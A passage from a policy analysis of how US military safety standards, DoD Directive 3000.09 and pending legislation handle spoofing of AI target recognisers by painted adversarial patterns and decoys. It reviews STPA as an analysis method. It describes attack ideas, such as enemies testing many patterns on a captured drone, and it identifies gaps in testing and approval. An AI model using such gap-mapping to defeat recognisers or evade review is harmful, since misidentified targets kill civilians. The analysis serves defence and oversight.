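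A recogniser that nobody can fully analyse can therefore still reach troops. The High rating would alert the official that analysis is missing, but a network that resists most patterns would get the same rating as one that any sticker can fool.

### Whether an attack can be an accident

MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as something that results in "unintentional death" or other harm, and a hazard as something that could lead to an "unplanned event". Security engineers instead start with a person who wants to cause harm, and work out what that person can reach and would try. The mandatory sections of the standard's 2012 text do not mention enemies, adversaries or attacks, and they mention security only once, in a list of what a system specification contains.

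The standard also leaves other disciplines to manage their own hazards, although it directs them to coordinate. Its optional task for writing a safety plan gives examples of specialists to involve, including experts in logistics, reliability, human factors and medicine, but not security. The Joint Services guide lists hardware, software and human error in the heading of its step for finding a hazard's causes.

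A safety engineer could reasonably conclude from this that attacks are the cybersecurity team's responsibility. But that team may see no reason to investigate a bus with a painted roof, because no one has broken into a computer system.

The same separation exists in civil aviation. Aerospace America reports that a committee revising two safety standards deliberately left out cybersecurity. A member said the committee prefers to wait when the industry may not yet agree on a new subject.

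However, MIL-STD-882E can also be read more broadly, and that reading is probably better. "Unintentional" describes the death and need not apply to everything that led to it. The drone's owners did not intend to kill the passengers, whatever the person who painted the roof intended. The standard defines a causal factor as one or several "mechanisms that trigger the hazard", with no exception for mechanisms that an enemy supplies. Analysts must also consider the operational environment, which for a weapon normally includes people trying to defeat it. An engineer could therefore list the painted pattern as a cause of the bus hazard under the standard's existing definitions.

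Some Navy specialists already read it this way. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), a conference talk giving a Navy safety engineer's own views, includes deception and false data among the causes of hazards. But another slide puts the question of what a malicious adversary could do under "other issues related to safety".

The broader reading allows engineers to consider spoofing but does not require it, so two teams could both follow the standard for the same drone and only one might record spoofing as a cause. The reading also works better for false alarms than for misses. If a pattern hides an enemy tank that then kills friendly soldiers, the enemy intended those deaths and the drone only failed to prevent them. A missile fired at a plywood launcher fits even less well, because whoever built the decoy meant to use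 up the missile. Such failures belong more naturally in performance testing.

Recognition failures that no enemy causes raise no question about intent, but analysts who look only for broken parts can still overlook them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes ISO 21448, an international standard for systems that work as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities. A recogniser trained in summer and used in snow is one example. MIL-STD-882E defines a hazard broadly enough to include this case, but its mandatory text has no separate step for finding the limits of a system's capabilities.

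### Probabilities when someone is choosing

If the drone's engineers record the painted pattern as a cause, they still have to rate the probability of the mishap, and the usual methods assume that nobody is trying to make it happen.

If a camera and a thermal sensor each mistake an ordinary bus for a tank once in 1,000 times, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same bus once in a million times. That is around the standard's threshold for "improbable". But if an enemy paints the bus's roof and adds a heater to imitate a tank, both errors have the same cause, and the two error rates can no longer be multiplied.

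Opponents can also discard what doesn't work. Suppose a randomly chosen pattern has a 5 per cent chance of fooling the recogniser reliably. A tester who tries one pattern will probably find no problem. If an enemy can try k different patterns on a captured drone, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

assuming that the patterns succeed or fail independently. With 50 patterns, the chance is 92 per cent, and the enemy will then use the one that worked.

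The standard gives preference to representative data on how often a hazard occurs, where such data exist. A new kind of deception has no recorded cases, but that is little indication of how common it will become once an enemy knows that it works. How often an enemy tries it also depends partly on the weapon's design, since enemies will try more often against a drone that is easy to fool.

The choice of probability affects who must approve the weapon. If the engineers use the error rate on ordinary buses and call the mishap improbable, the first table gives a Medium risk. If they allow for an enemy and call it occasional, the risk is High. A representative of the users must formally agree to a High risk but not to a Medium one, so leaving the enemy out of the analysis might leave the units that would face the deception without a formal say.

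The software criticality index avoids this difficulty because it depends only on control and severity. The drone's recogniser is at index 1 however often an enemy might attack it. The standard can therefore already require more work without a probability estimate, and its weakness is the kind of work it requires. Index 1 requires an analysis of the code, and it could in principle also require the programme to measure robust accuracy under a stated threat model. A later section describes methods that analyse accidents and attacks together.

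### The Navy's lists of what can go wrong

The most detailed public attempts to fit machine learning into MIL-STD-882E come from papers given at a Naval Postgraduate School symposium in May 2021. One of them, *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021), lists 31 root causes of failure in eight groups, including unrepresentative training data, inputs that the system was not built to handle, and operators who trust the system too much. The last group is adversarial attacks, which includes deception as well as hacking. Since a weapon has at least 15 functions that might fail, Nagy and Miller count at least 465 combinations of cause and function for the Navy's weapon safety office to assess.

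Their separate list of failure modes is less helpful for spoofing. Its "cyber attack" group covers cases in which an enemy takes control of the system, jams it, gains access to its information or corrupts its results. A painted roof fits only the last of these, and loosely. An engineer who began with this list might think mainly about intruders. Neither list includes a test for whether a given recogniser has the weakness.

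In one example, they imagine an algorithm that is right 90 per cent of the time at distinguishing a church steeple, a hospital tower and a missile launcher. They infer a 10 per cent likelihood that it will pick a church or hospital as the target. That does not follow, because some or all of the errors could be launchers that it mistook for steeples.

Since a code check is impractical, both papers recommend making the machine-learning function less critical by giving people more control. Their example is an invented mission in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient. A neural network recognises that person from colour and infrared images, and delivery to anyone else counts as a catastrophic mishap. Nagy and Miller describe a control screen on which the user can check the recipient by eye, take over the robot, change the score needed for a match or cancel the delivery.

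This advice helps against some deceptions but not others. An operator who had to approve the drone's shot would probably recognise a bus with a strange pattern on its roof, but might approve a shot at a civilian lorry with fake launch tubes, because that disguise also works on people. An operator looking at the same image as the recogniser is not an independent safeguard against a deception that works on both, so it is doubtful that the recogniser would qualify for category 3.

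The operator also needs time and a reason to doubt the machine. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had at most about a minute, and they had learned in training to trust the system. Nagy and Sivapragasam's own list of stakeholders in the robots includes a "warfighter" who assumes that the AI is safe and does not know how little analysis supports that assumption.

Adding an operator can change the index from 1 to 2, which removes the code check. Nagy and Miller say this resolves the problem of evaluating critical functions. The programme would lose little protection against spoofing, since the code check would not have found the pattern. But the network would be as easy to fool as before, and nobody would have measured how easily it can be fooled.

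Nagy later produced guidelines, summarised in Green's talk, that set out fourteen level-of-rigor tasks for AI. The tasks cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. Which tasks apply depends on how much confidence the programme needs. Each task gives developers questions to answer about the function's safety and reliability. These tasks come closer to replacing code analysis than anything in MIL-STD-882E does.

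### Change 1 and the unfinished revision

The Pentagon amended the standard in September 2023 to address civilian harm. Its 2022 action plan on the subject had called for safety reviews to consider features such as a way to abort an attack after launch. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the edits in what became Change 1. Some define civilian harm and add its mitigation to the examples of requirements that a programme must identify. The rest are mostly updates and clarifications, and none concerns AI or autonomy.

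The action plan had an objective on reducing target misidentification, but the instruction to update MIL-STD-882E came under a different one, on understanding the civilian environment.

Change 1 may still help an engineer who wants to record spoofing. Its definition of civilian harm covers civilian deaths and injuries from military operations and does not contain the word "unintentional". A programme could therefore treat the patterned bus as a civilian-harm problem without deciding whether an attack can be an accident. But Change 1 only directs programmes to identify the civilian-harm requirements that apply to them, so a requirement to test for deception would have to come from elsewhere.

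AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page for acquisition staff, states that programmes must assess hazards involving AI and autonomous weapons as part of system safety. It cites no source for this, and the edits Hales lists include nothing similar. At the October 2023 conference where Hales also spoke, Green said that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning.

According to Green, the Air Force, which maintains the standard, drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. The cover letter said that software hazard analysis had long assumed deterministic software, and called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft brought AI into the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors, but its AI criticality matrix and index, intended as counterparts to the existing matrix for ordinary software, were unfinished.

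In February 2021 the Pentagon decided to set up a joint working group on the standard's future. Federal agencies must use non-government standards where practical, so the group looked for a replacement first. Hales reports that it identified 31 candidates, found only one worth evaluating in full and rejected it in December 2022. Among other faults, the candidate gave too little guidance on analysing hazards that involve hardware, software and people. The group then began studying the gaps in MIL-STD-882E.

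According to DeLuca and Vega (2024), the study had found 62 gaps in *MIL-STD-882E* by October 2024. The Pentagon had not yet decided whether to revise the standard, cancel it or replace parts of it. If it chose to revise the standard, the Air Force would publish the changes in stages, first as MIL-STD-882F and then as MIL-STD-882G.

Training has moved faster. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, describe an introductory course for safety engineers that includes a lesson on a criticality index for AI and machine-learning functions. The course also teaches students to identify evidence that a programme has completed its AI level-of-rigor tasks. It builds on MIL-STD-882E with Change 1 and on separate guidance for machine learning.

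The existing standard was still in use on 1 May 2026, when the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued a safety supplement for one of its test centres that refers to MIL-STD-882E with Change 1. The centre rates risks on its own matrix, but the supplement treats a High risk on that matrix as equivalent to a High risk under the standard.

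## Autonomy review under DoD Directive 3000.09

MIL-STD-882E does not require engineers to consider spoofing, so any duty to test for deception must come from another rule. The obvious candidate is Directive 3000.09, which mentions spoofing and decoys and applies to armed drones and to guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

### Which text is in force

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a further review every year. As far as public reporting shows, the Pentagon had not issued the update by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the department's latest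 plans for autonomous weapons on 2 December without mentioning a new directive.

The Pentagon could have updated Directive 3000.09 without publishing the change. It revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. Congress should still hear of any change to the directive, because the Secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days and give the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The text of 25 January 2023 remains the latest version that outsiders can assess.

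NSPM-11 gives some idea of what an update would contain, because the new text has to agree with the memorandum's general policy. That policy calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including outside the intended operating conditions. This definition clearly covers a recogniser trained in summer and used in snow, but it less clearly covers one fooled by a deceptive pattern on the roof of a bus, since it does not mention deliberately caused failures. It also does not specify the level of performance to be maintained.

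Another order in NSPM-11 could matter more for testing. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to send White House officials standard methods for testing AI in national security systems. Those methods might specify how to measure resistance to deception, but the memorandum allows for classified versions, so the public may never see them.

### What the directive requires of a weapon

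DoD Directive 3000.09 calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive enemy changes its decoys after seeing which ones fail, so a developer who tests only against last year's decoys has arguably not met the requirement. "Practicable" excludes attacks that an enemy could not carry out, such as editing single pixels inside a drone's camera, but it includes paint and fake launch tubes.

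A separate clause requires the military services to design AI-enabled weapons to be "resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". This is the closest either regime comes to a rule about deceived recognisers. Engineers could list the clause among the outside requirements in the first step of a hazard analysis, then trace it through the design to a test.

In testing, the directive requires evaluators to confirm that the AI "is robust according to design requirements", so the programme's specification determines what they check. If the specification sets limits only on mistakes about ordinary buses, evaluators can report that the AI is robust without showing it a painted one. The weapon might still fall short of the design clause, but nobody would have evidence of it.

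The directive also requires each attack to stay within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get instructions from an operator. This limits the damage a spoofed recogniser can do, since a drone confined to two kilometres of road will encounter fewer buses than one that roams a province. It does not protect a painted bus on that stretch of road, because a score of 0.84 for "tank" does not cause the software to break off.

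### What each programme must decide for itself

Testing a system against deception needs a threat model, a metric, a threshold and a written record. The table shows the directive's closest wording alongside what a programme would still have to decide.

| Needed for the test | Nearest wording in the directive | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | "Possible adversary actions" | Whether the enemy has a captured weapon, a copy of the model or neither, and what it can afford |
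| Metric | Performance, reliability, effectiveness and similar terms | Whether to count the average result over all deceptions or the worst one |
| Threshold | "Sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels" | The highest tolerable rate of unintended engagements, per shot or per mission |
| Record | Test plans, a legal review and a note of any exemption | Whether anyone must report attempts to deceive the recogniser |

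These choices can decide whether a weapon passes. Suppose testers paint ten patterns on bus roofs and fly the drone past each one 100 times. The recogniser mistakes the bus for a tank once with each of nine patterns and 60 times with the tenth. The average error rate is 6.9 per cent, and the worst is 60 per cent. With a limit of 10 per cent, the weapon would pass on the average but fail on the worst case. An enemy with a captured drone would find the tenth pattern and use only that one, so the worst case is a better measure of that threat. An enemy who had to guess might do no better than the average. The directive is compatible with either calculation.

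The directive does assign officials to develop some of what is missing. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees metrics for tests during development, the director of operational test and evaluation oversees standards for realistic trials, and the chief digital and AI officer issues guidance on testing AI. Oddly, the under secretary must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for every element of a weapon except the AI. For the AI, the two offices have to derive testable requirements from the department's ethical principles and its 2022 *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which also supplies the directive's definition of "robust AI".

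Under the most relevant principle, AI should be reliable and tested within its "defined uses". Spotting tanks on a road is a defined use, but it is open to interpretation whether that use covers a bus disguised as a tank on the same road. The programme would have to settle this before designing the test.

The department has few people to help with such questions. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the ten said their requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, which come from the 2021 memo behind the Pathway. The division that helps teach those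 guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is too small a sample to show how common the problem is among weapons.

### A secure camera and a false tank

The directive requires "appropriate" system safety, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, and refers programmes to two other documents for the details. The first, MIL-STD-882E, leaves it to outside rules to require any testing for deception, so a programme manager who consulted it would end up back at the directive.

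The second document is DoD Instruction 8500.01, the Pentagon's general cybersecurity instruction, first issued in 2014. Cybersecurity protects computers, communications and the information in them, and aims to keep that information confidential, intact and available. White House policy in NSPM-11 defines AI security in the same three terms.

Suppose the drone's camera digitally signs every frame, and the recogniser accepts only signed frames. If an intruder substitutes a false image or changes one pixel in transit, the signature does not match and the software rejects the frame. But light from the bus's painted roof enters the lens before the camera signs the frame. The signature is therefore valid, because the frame came from that camera and nobody has altered it since. The system meets all three aims of cybersecurity, but the recogniser still scores the bus 0.84 for "tank".

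The directive's cyber tests must show that a weapon can survive in "contested cyberspace", so they also do not cover spoofing that uses a physical object such as a bus roof.

Cybersecurity does make deception harder indirectly. Encryption and a mechanism that erases the model after capture would keep an enemy from testing patterns on a stolen model or a captured drone. They would not stop an enemy from testing them on a substitute or from building a convincing launcher out of plywood.

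The mismatch extends to the checks before fielding. Senior officials must verify that safety, anti-tamper, cyber survivability, operational resilience and cybersecurity measures are in place to minimise failures. The directive counts jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes of failure, so this purpose is broader than most of the listed measures. A programme might stretch "operational resilience" to include a recogniser's ability to withstand decoys, but it could also read the term as the ability to keep computers running during an attack.

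The Pentagon has since adopted an AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September 2026, an instruction has limited Pentagon organisations that develop proprietary software to AI services that meet the guide's cybersecurity requirements and have formal authorisation. This protects the code that programmers give to an AI assistant, so it could keep a drone's targeting software out of a public chatbot, but it does not affect how the drone interprets a camera image of a roof. A security team could choose to apply the guide to a recogniser, and might then consider testing deceptive inputs, but the 2023 directive does not mention the guide.

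### Who approves an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. For large programmes, formal development starts at Milestone B, a decision point after early design work. Before fielding, the weapon needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Fielding includes giving troops a prototype for operational use, so even an experimental weapon needs the second approval before troops use it in operations.

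A working group prepares the reviews. Its members represent the four officials' offices, the general counsel, the AI office, the operational test office and several parts of the Joint Staff. Some of them should know about adversarial examples, and any member could ask for the results of attacks on the recogniser, but nobody is specifically assigned to do so.

In the first review, officials must verify that plans exist to test the weapon under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". In the second, they must verify that the tests "assess" its performance under those conditions. The directive uses stronger wording for another item, requiring tests to "have demonstrated" that developers can reprogramme the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Read literally, the text requires officials to confirm that someone measured the weapon's performance against an enemy,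 but it does not tie approval to any result. Officials can still refuse a weapon that performed badly, and the general requirement for sufficient confidence gives them grounds to do so.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver covers the review and its checks but not the directive's separate testing section. According to AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, an enacted measure requires the department to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and the expected duration.

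Outsiders know little about how strict the reviews are in practice. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and to which weapons. Reviewing officials may routinely demand results from adversarial attack tests, which the directive does not mention, or they may never have seen any.

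### Weapons that need no senior review

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior officials' review if they have no mode meant to work autonomously. A recogniser that draws a box around a vehicle and waits for an operator to select it therefore needs no such review, however easy it is to fool. The reasoning is presumably that the operator will catch its mistakes, but a lorry with fake launch tubes may fool both the operator and the recogniser.

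The Department of Defense's definition of semi-autonomous weapons also includes some missiles that find their target after launch. They qualify if procedures make it as likely as possible that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are those an operator chose. The procedures control where and when the seeker searches, but the enemy can affect what is there. If an operator fires at two tanks behind a ridge and the enemy has parked a disguised bus between them, the seeker has three possible targets in view, and no operator chooses among them.

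A delay between choosing a target and attacking it creates a similar problem. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to strike a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance flight saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may search for them one by one. If they may, the recogniser determines which vehicles belonged to the formation, and the operator's earlier choice of target offers little protection against any decoys the crews have left behind.

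Sometimes an exempt weapon differs from one that needs review only in the procedure for using it. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but wait for an operator to decide whether to attack. Commanders must get approval before using an exempt weapon autonomously. This requirement is a real safeguard, but it comes late if the programme tested its target recogniser on the assumption that a person would check every result.

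Some fully autonomous weapons are exempt too. They include human-supervised weapons that defend a base, a crewed ship or vehicle, or a deployed drone. The supervisor must be able to stop them, and they may select only equipment as targets. For bases and crewed platforms, the exemption covers only attacks that are massed or leave little time to respond. A Patriot battery guarding troops in automatic mode would probably qualify, although crew supervision did not prevent the shootdowns of 2003. The remaining exemption is for autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

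All these weapons still have to undergo the directive's testing, but the exemption means that the most senior officials do not review the results. Before development and again before fielding, programmes should record why the weapons are exempt.

The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it probably does not cover a program such as Maven when it only compiles a list of targets for planners. A false launcher on that list could reach a pilot as a set of coordinates, with no sign that software had chosen it. NDTV reports that the revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes a future shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor. More of the judgement could then take place in software that the directive does not cover.

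### Retraining and retesting

DoD Directive 3000.09 covers change more thoroughly than deception. Before fielding, officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in the operating environment, the data inputs and the way troops use the weapon. These changes describe distribution shift fairly well. The services must also watch for changes that require more testing to show that a weapon still avoids unintended engagements.

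The clause does not state how large a change has to be or how quickly anyone must react to it. In the survey that KJZZ reported, three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

Testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogramme a weapon's AI with new data, which is a sensible response to an enemy who keeps building new decoys. But a quick update can introduce errors. After the initial operational test, the directive requires "appropriate" testing of further changes to ensure that they have not weakened critical safety features. It places special emphasis on new operating states, such as a new mode for searching or firing. A retrained recogniser can keep the same operating states but classify objects differently in all of them, so evaluators would have to rely on the general requirement for "appropriate" testing.

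A modified weapon needs a new review by senior officials if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The reference to countermeasures is one of the directive's better features, because it means a new kind of deception can be a reason to reconsider a weapon. However, it applies only to modified weapons. If the enemy invents a decoy and nobody updates the drone, the decoy can trigger monitoring and tests but not a new senior review.

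"Substantially" is also hard to apply to a network that developers retrain often. If every weekly update counted as a substantial change, the three officials would face about 50 reviews a year for one weapon. But updates too small to count individually could add up to a substantial change. If each update altered 2 per cent of the recogniser's answers on a fixed set of images, up to 40 per cent of the answers could differ from the approved version's after 20 updates. A programme could prevent this by comparing each update with the approved version instead of the previous one, but the directive does not require this.

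### Whether general wording is enough

Michael Horowitz, who led the directive's 2023 revision, regards the policy's adaptability as a strength. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he was not especially worried about another update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called the senior review under the 2012 text "incredibly rigorous". Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, judged that the 2023 revision clarified the policy without changing it much.

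There are good, though limited, reasons for the directive's general wording. The directive covers naval guns, radar-guided missiles and small drones with cameras. A limit on pixel changes would not apply to a radar seeker, and a false-alarm rate that is tolerable on the open sea could be disastrous beside a village. The directive therefore matches the standard of testing to the possible consequences. According to Just Security, American diplomats defended another of its phrases, "appropriate levels of human judgment", on similar grounds in 2016, describing it as deliberately flexible. An enemy might also use a public threshold to work out how good a decoy has to be.

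But these arguments only count against setting one number for every weapon. A rule could still require each programme to write down which attacker it assumes, how it measures deception and what result it will accept. Such a rule would suit a naval gun as well as a drone, and the answers could stay classified.

Defenders can reply that competent testers do this anyway and that the directive merely restates sound practice. The Patriot record gives some reason for doubt, because the Army never tested its assumption that operators would make up for the system's known errors.

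Human Rights Watch (2023) agrees with Kahn that the revision did not radically change the policy, but draws the opposite conclusion. It calls the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons, though it accepts that the department is serious about having rules. Better tests against decoys would not satisfy Human Rights Watch, because its objections go far beyond spoofing.

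Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, came closer to the problem a week after NSPM-11. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that enemies might cause such incidents on purpose through "manipulation of hastily fielded systems". The United States depends on allies for bases and for permission to fly over their territory, and an ally might withdraw both after an American weapon killed its citizens. In one of six questions, Gallego asked how the department would balance rapid adoption against the risk of manipulation designed to cause this kind of harm.

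For an enemy with that aim, the wrongful strike is the whole point, and one may be enough. Suppose a disguise makes a weapon attack the wrong vehicle once in 1,000 encounters. If the enemy can stage 500 independent encounters, the chance of at least one such strike is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰,

or about 39 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take some 3,000 trials without an error, and the trials would have to include the disguise. Gallego's letter cites no case in which an enemy has tried this. It also credits the existing directive with making weapons "suitably robust to adversarial manipulation", which assumes more than the text can guarantee, since each programme decides what is suitable.

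He asked for answers by 26 June. The week after he wrote, before the deadline, NOTUS reported that he had heard nothing. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not an operator in the loop, and it sets out a process for approving weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. The official's statement did not address what would happen if an enemy deceived the operator and the software at the same time.

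### The 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its version of the annual defence authorisation bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), to the full chamber on 15 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would write the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment into law and require designs that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. NOTUS reports that it would also turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The department would have to report incidents involving such weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress.

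Those reports could provide evidence about deception only if the testers had looked for it. A committee that received a thorough account of trials against ordinary traffic would still not know how the weapon handles a disguised lorry.

The House committee's version would instead direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive could then cover software that suggests targets long before anyone launches a weapon, which its current text probably does not.

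The Senate version would also authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that this largely matches the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth proposed on 30 September. According to Vincent, the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A single command could test decoys against drones faster than four services working separately, but it would also have a strong incentive to pass weapons it had been ordered to field quickly. In early October it was still unclear whether the final bill would include the provision.

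The most direct proposal on spoofing is in a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June. It would extend senior review, with some exceptions, to semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or prioritise targets. Weapons would have to show operators, in real time or close to it, the quality and sufficiency of the data they were using, and record how they selected each target. Investigators could use those records to find out whether a pattern or a decoy had caused a wrongful strike. The bill would also make it law that AI in weapons must be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". That wording comes from the 2023 directive, and the clause adds no threat model, metric or threshold.

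## Methods that analyse accidents and attacks together

Senator Schiff's bill and Directive 3000.09 both call for weapons that resist "adversarial attacks and spoofing", but neither gives engineers a way to turn that phrase into a list of tests. MIL-STD-882E has a method for finding hazards, but engineers can follow it without considering an enemy. Since about 2013, researchers have been combining safety and security analysis, and at least one US Army office has begun to use a method that came from this work.

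### Unsafe commands instead of broken parts

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) finds hazards by starting from the commands a system must not give. Older methods divide a system into parts, ask how each might fail and combine the probabilities. Leveson and Thomas (2018) object in the *STPA Handbook* that many accidents happen without any part failing. In one of their examples, Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles when a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and, as planned, tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live one.

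STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses commands using a process model, its picture of what is going on. If the picture is wrong, the controller can give a dangerous command even if every part works. The method suits target recognition because a label such as "tank, 0.84" is part of the picture a weapon acts on.

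Analysts first agree which losses matter and which system states could lead to them in worst-case environmental conditions. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback. Next they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation. Finally, they work out how each could occur.

A controller can act unsafely by giving a command, failing to give it, giving it at the wrong time, or stopping it too late or too soon. An armed drone might fire at a bus, hold its fire while a tank shells friendly troops, or fire after the tank has driven off and a bus has taken its place. It might also stop guiding a missile before the missile arrives.

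Leveson and Thomas want each description to state the true situation, not what the controller believed. Their rule allows "the software releases a weapon on a non-target" but not "the software releases a weapon because it mistakes a bus for a tank", which assumes a cause. Leaving it open lets analysts list snow, plywood and paint together as possible causes.

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extended the method to attacks under the name STPA-Sec. STPA-Sec starts with the system structure that would let an attack succeed, whereas security analysts often start by asking who might attack and how. The early steps are the same as for accidents. Analysts consider enemies only in the last step, when they ask how someone could produce the same unsafe command on purpose.

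The handbook's version of that question for feedback is how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with or intercept it. Its examples are of an attacker faking, delaying, blocking or cutting power to an aircraft's wheel-speed signals. A painted roof is also spoofed feedback, but a team that worked only from these examples could easily miss it.

### One unsafe release, three causes

For the drone that patrols a road and fires at any vehicle its recogniser scores 0.80 or higher for "tank", the loss to prevent is the death of people who are not targets, and the unsafe action is "release weapon on a non-target". The table gives one accidental, one decoy and one adversarial cause. The first constraint refers to the operating envelope, the stated range of targets, terrain, weather, sensors and countermeasures for which a developer claims a given performance.

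| Cause | Scenario | Constraint | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Snow changes the outline of a bus, and a recogniser trained on summer images labels it "tank" | The weapon must not release outside its operating envelope | Trials in snow, including trials of whatever detects the snow |
| Decoy | A plywood tank stands beside an occupied farmhouse | The weapon must not release on visible appearance alone | Trials against good and bad copies, some of them heated |
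| Adversarial | A pattern on a bus's roof raises its score for "tank" to 0.84 | Surface markings must not be enough to cause a release | Attacks by a team that knows the model and its defences |

In the snow case, the camera supplies an accurate picture and the recogniser misreads it. Enforcing the constraint requires a detector that can tell when the drone has left its envelope. The National Academies point out that if this detector relies on machine learning, it will make errors too. The analysts therefore need a further scenario in which the detector classifies a snowy road as clear.

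The plywood tank fits one of the causes the handbook lists, sensors that give "correct but misleading information". The handbook's example is an aircraft skidding on locked wheels, whose sensors correctly indicate that the wheels are not turning. More training on camera images may do little to help a system tell a good copy from a real tank, so the constraint requires evidence other than appearance.

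The painted roof resembles the snow case, except that someone chose the pattern because it fools the system. Not flying the drone in winter satisfies the first constraint but doesn't address paint in summer. A thermal camera may help with both the plywood and the paint, but it stops helping if the enemy adds a heater.

The constraints can also conflict with the drone's purpose. If the drone holds its fire whenever it sees strange markings, the enemy will paint them on its tanks. *Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016) describes a similar problem in railways and power plants, where many systems stop when something goes wrong. Stopping prevents accidents but makes it easier for an attacker to shut the service down. STPA can catch this conflict because its list of unsafe actions also includes failing to fire at a tank that threatens friendly troops.

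Two features of STPA make it harder to leave an enemy out of the analysis. First, analysts must keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists, so "release weapon on a non-target" stays there after an operator with a stop button is added. Second, analysts do not need to estimate how likely a scenario is, so the painted bus stays on the list however improbable it seems. Under MIL-STD-882E, by contrast, leaving the enemy out can lower the probability rating and with it the level of approval required.

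A programme with limited money still has to decide what to fix first, and Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could cause. But all three scenarios in the table end in the same loss, so a pattern that works once in a million passes would rank equally with one that works every time.

The STPA Handbook reports that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. These results come from the method's own developers. They also concern hazard analysis in general, so they are at best indirect evidence that an STPA team would think of adversarial patterns.

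### Adding attackers to a safety case

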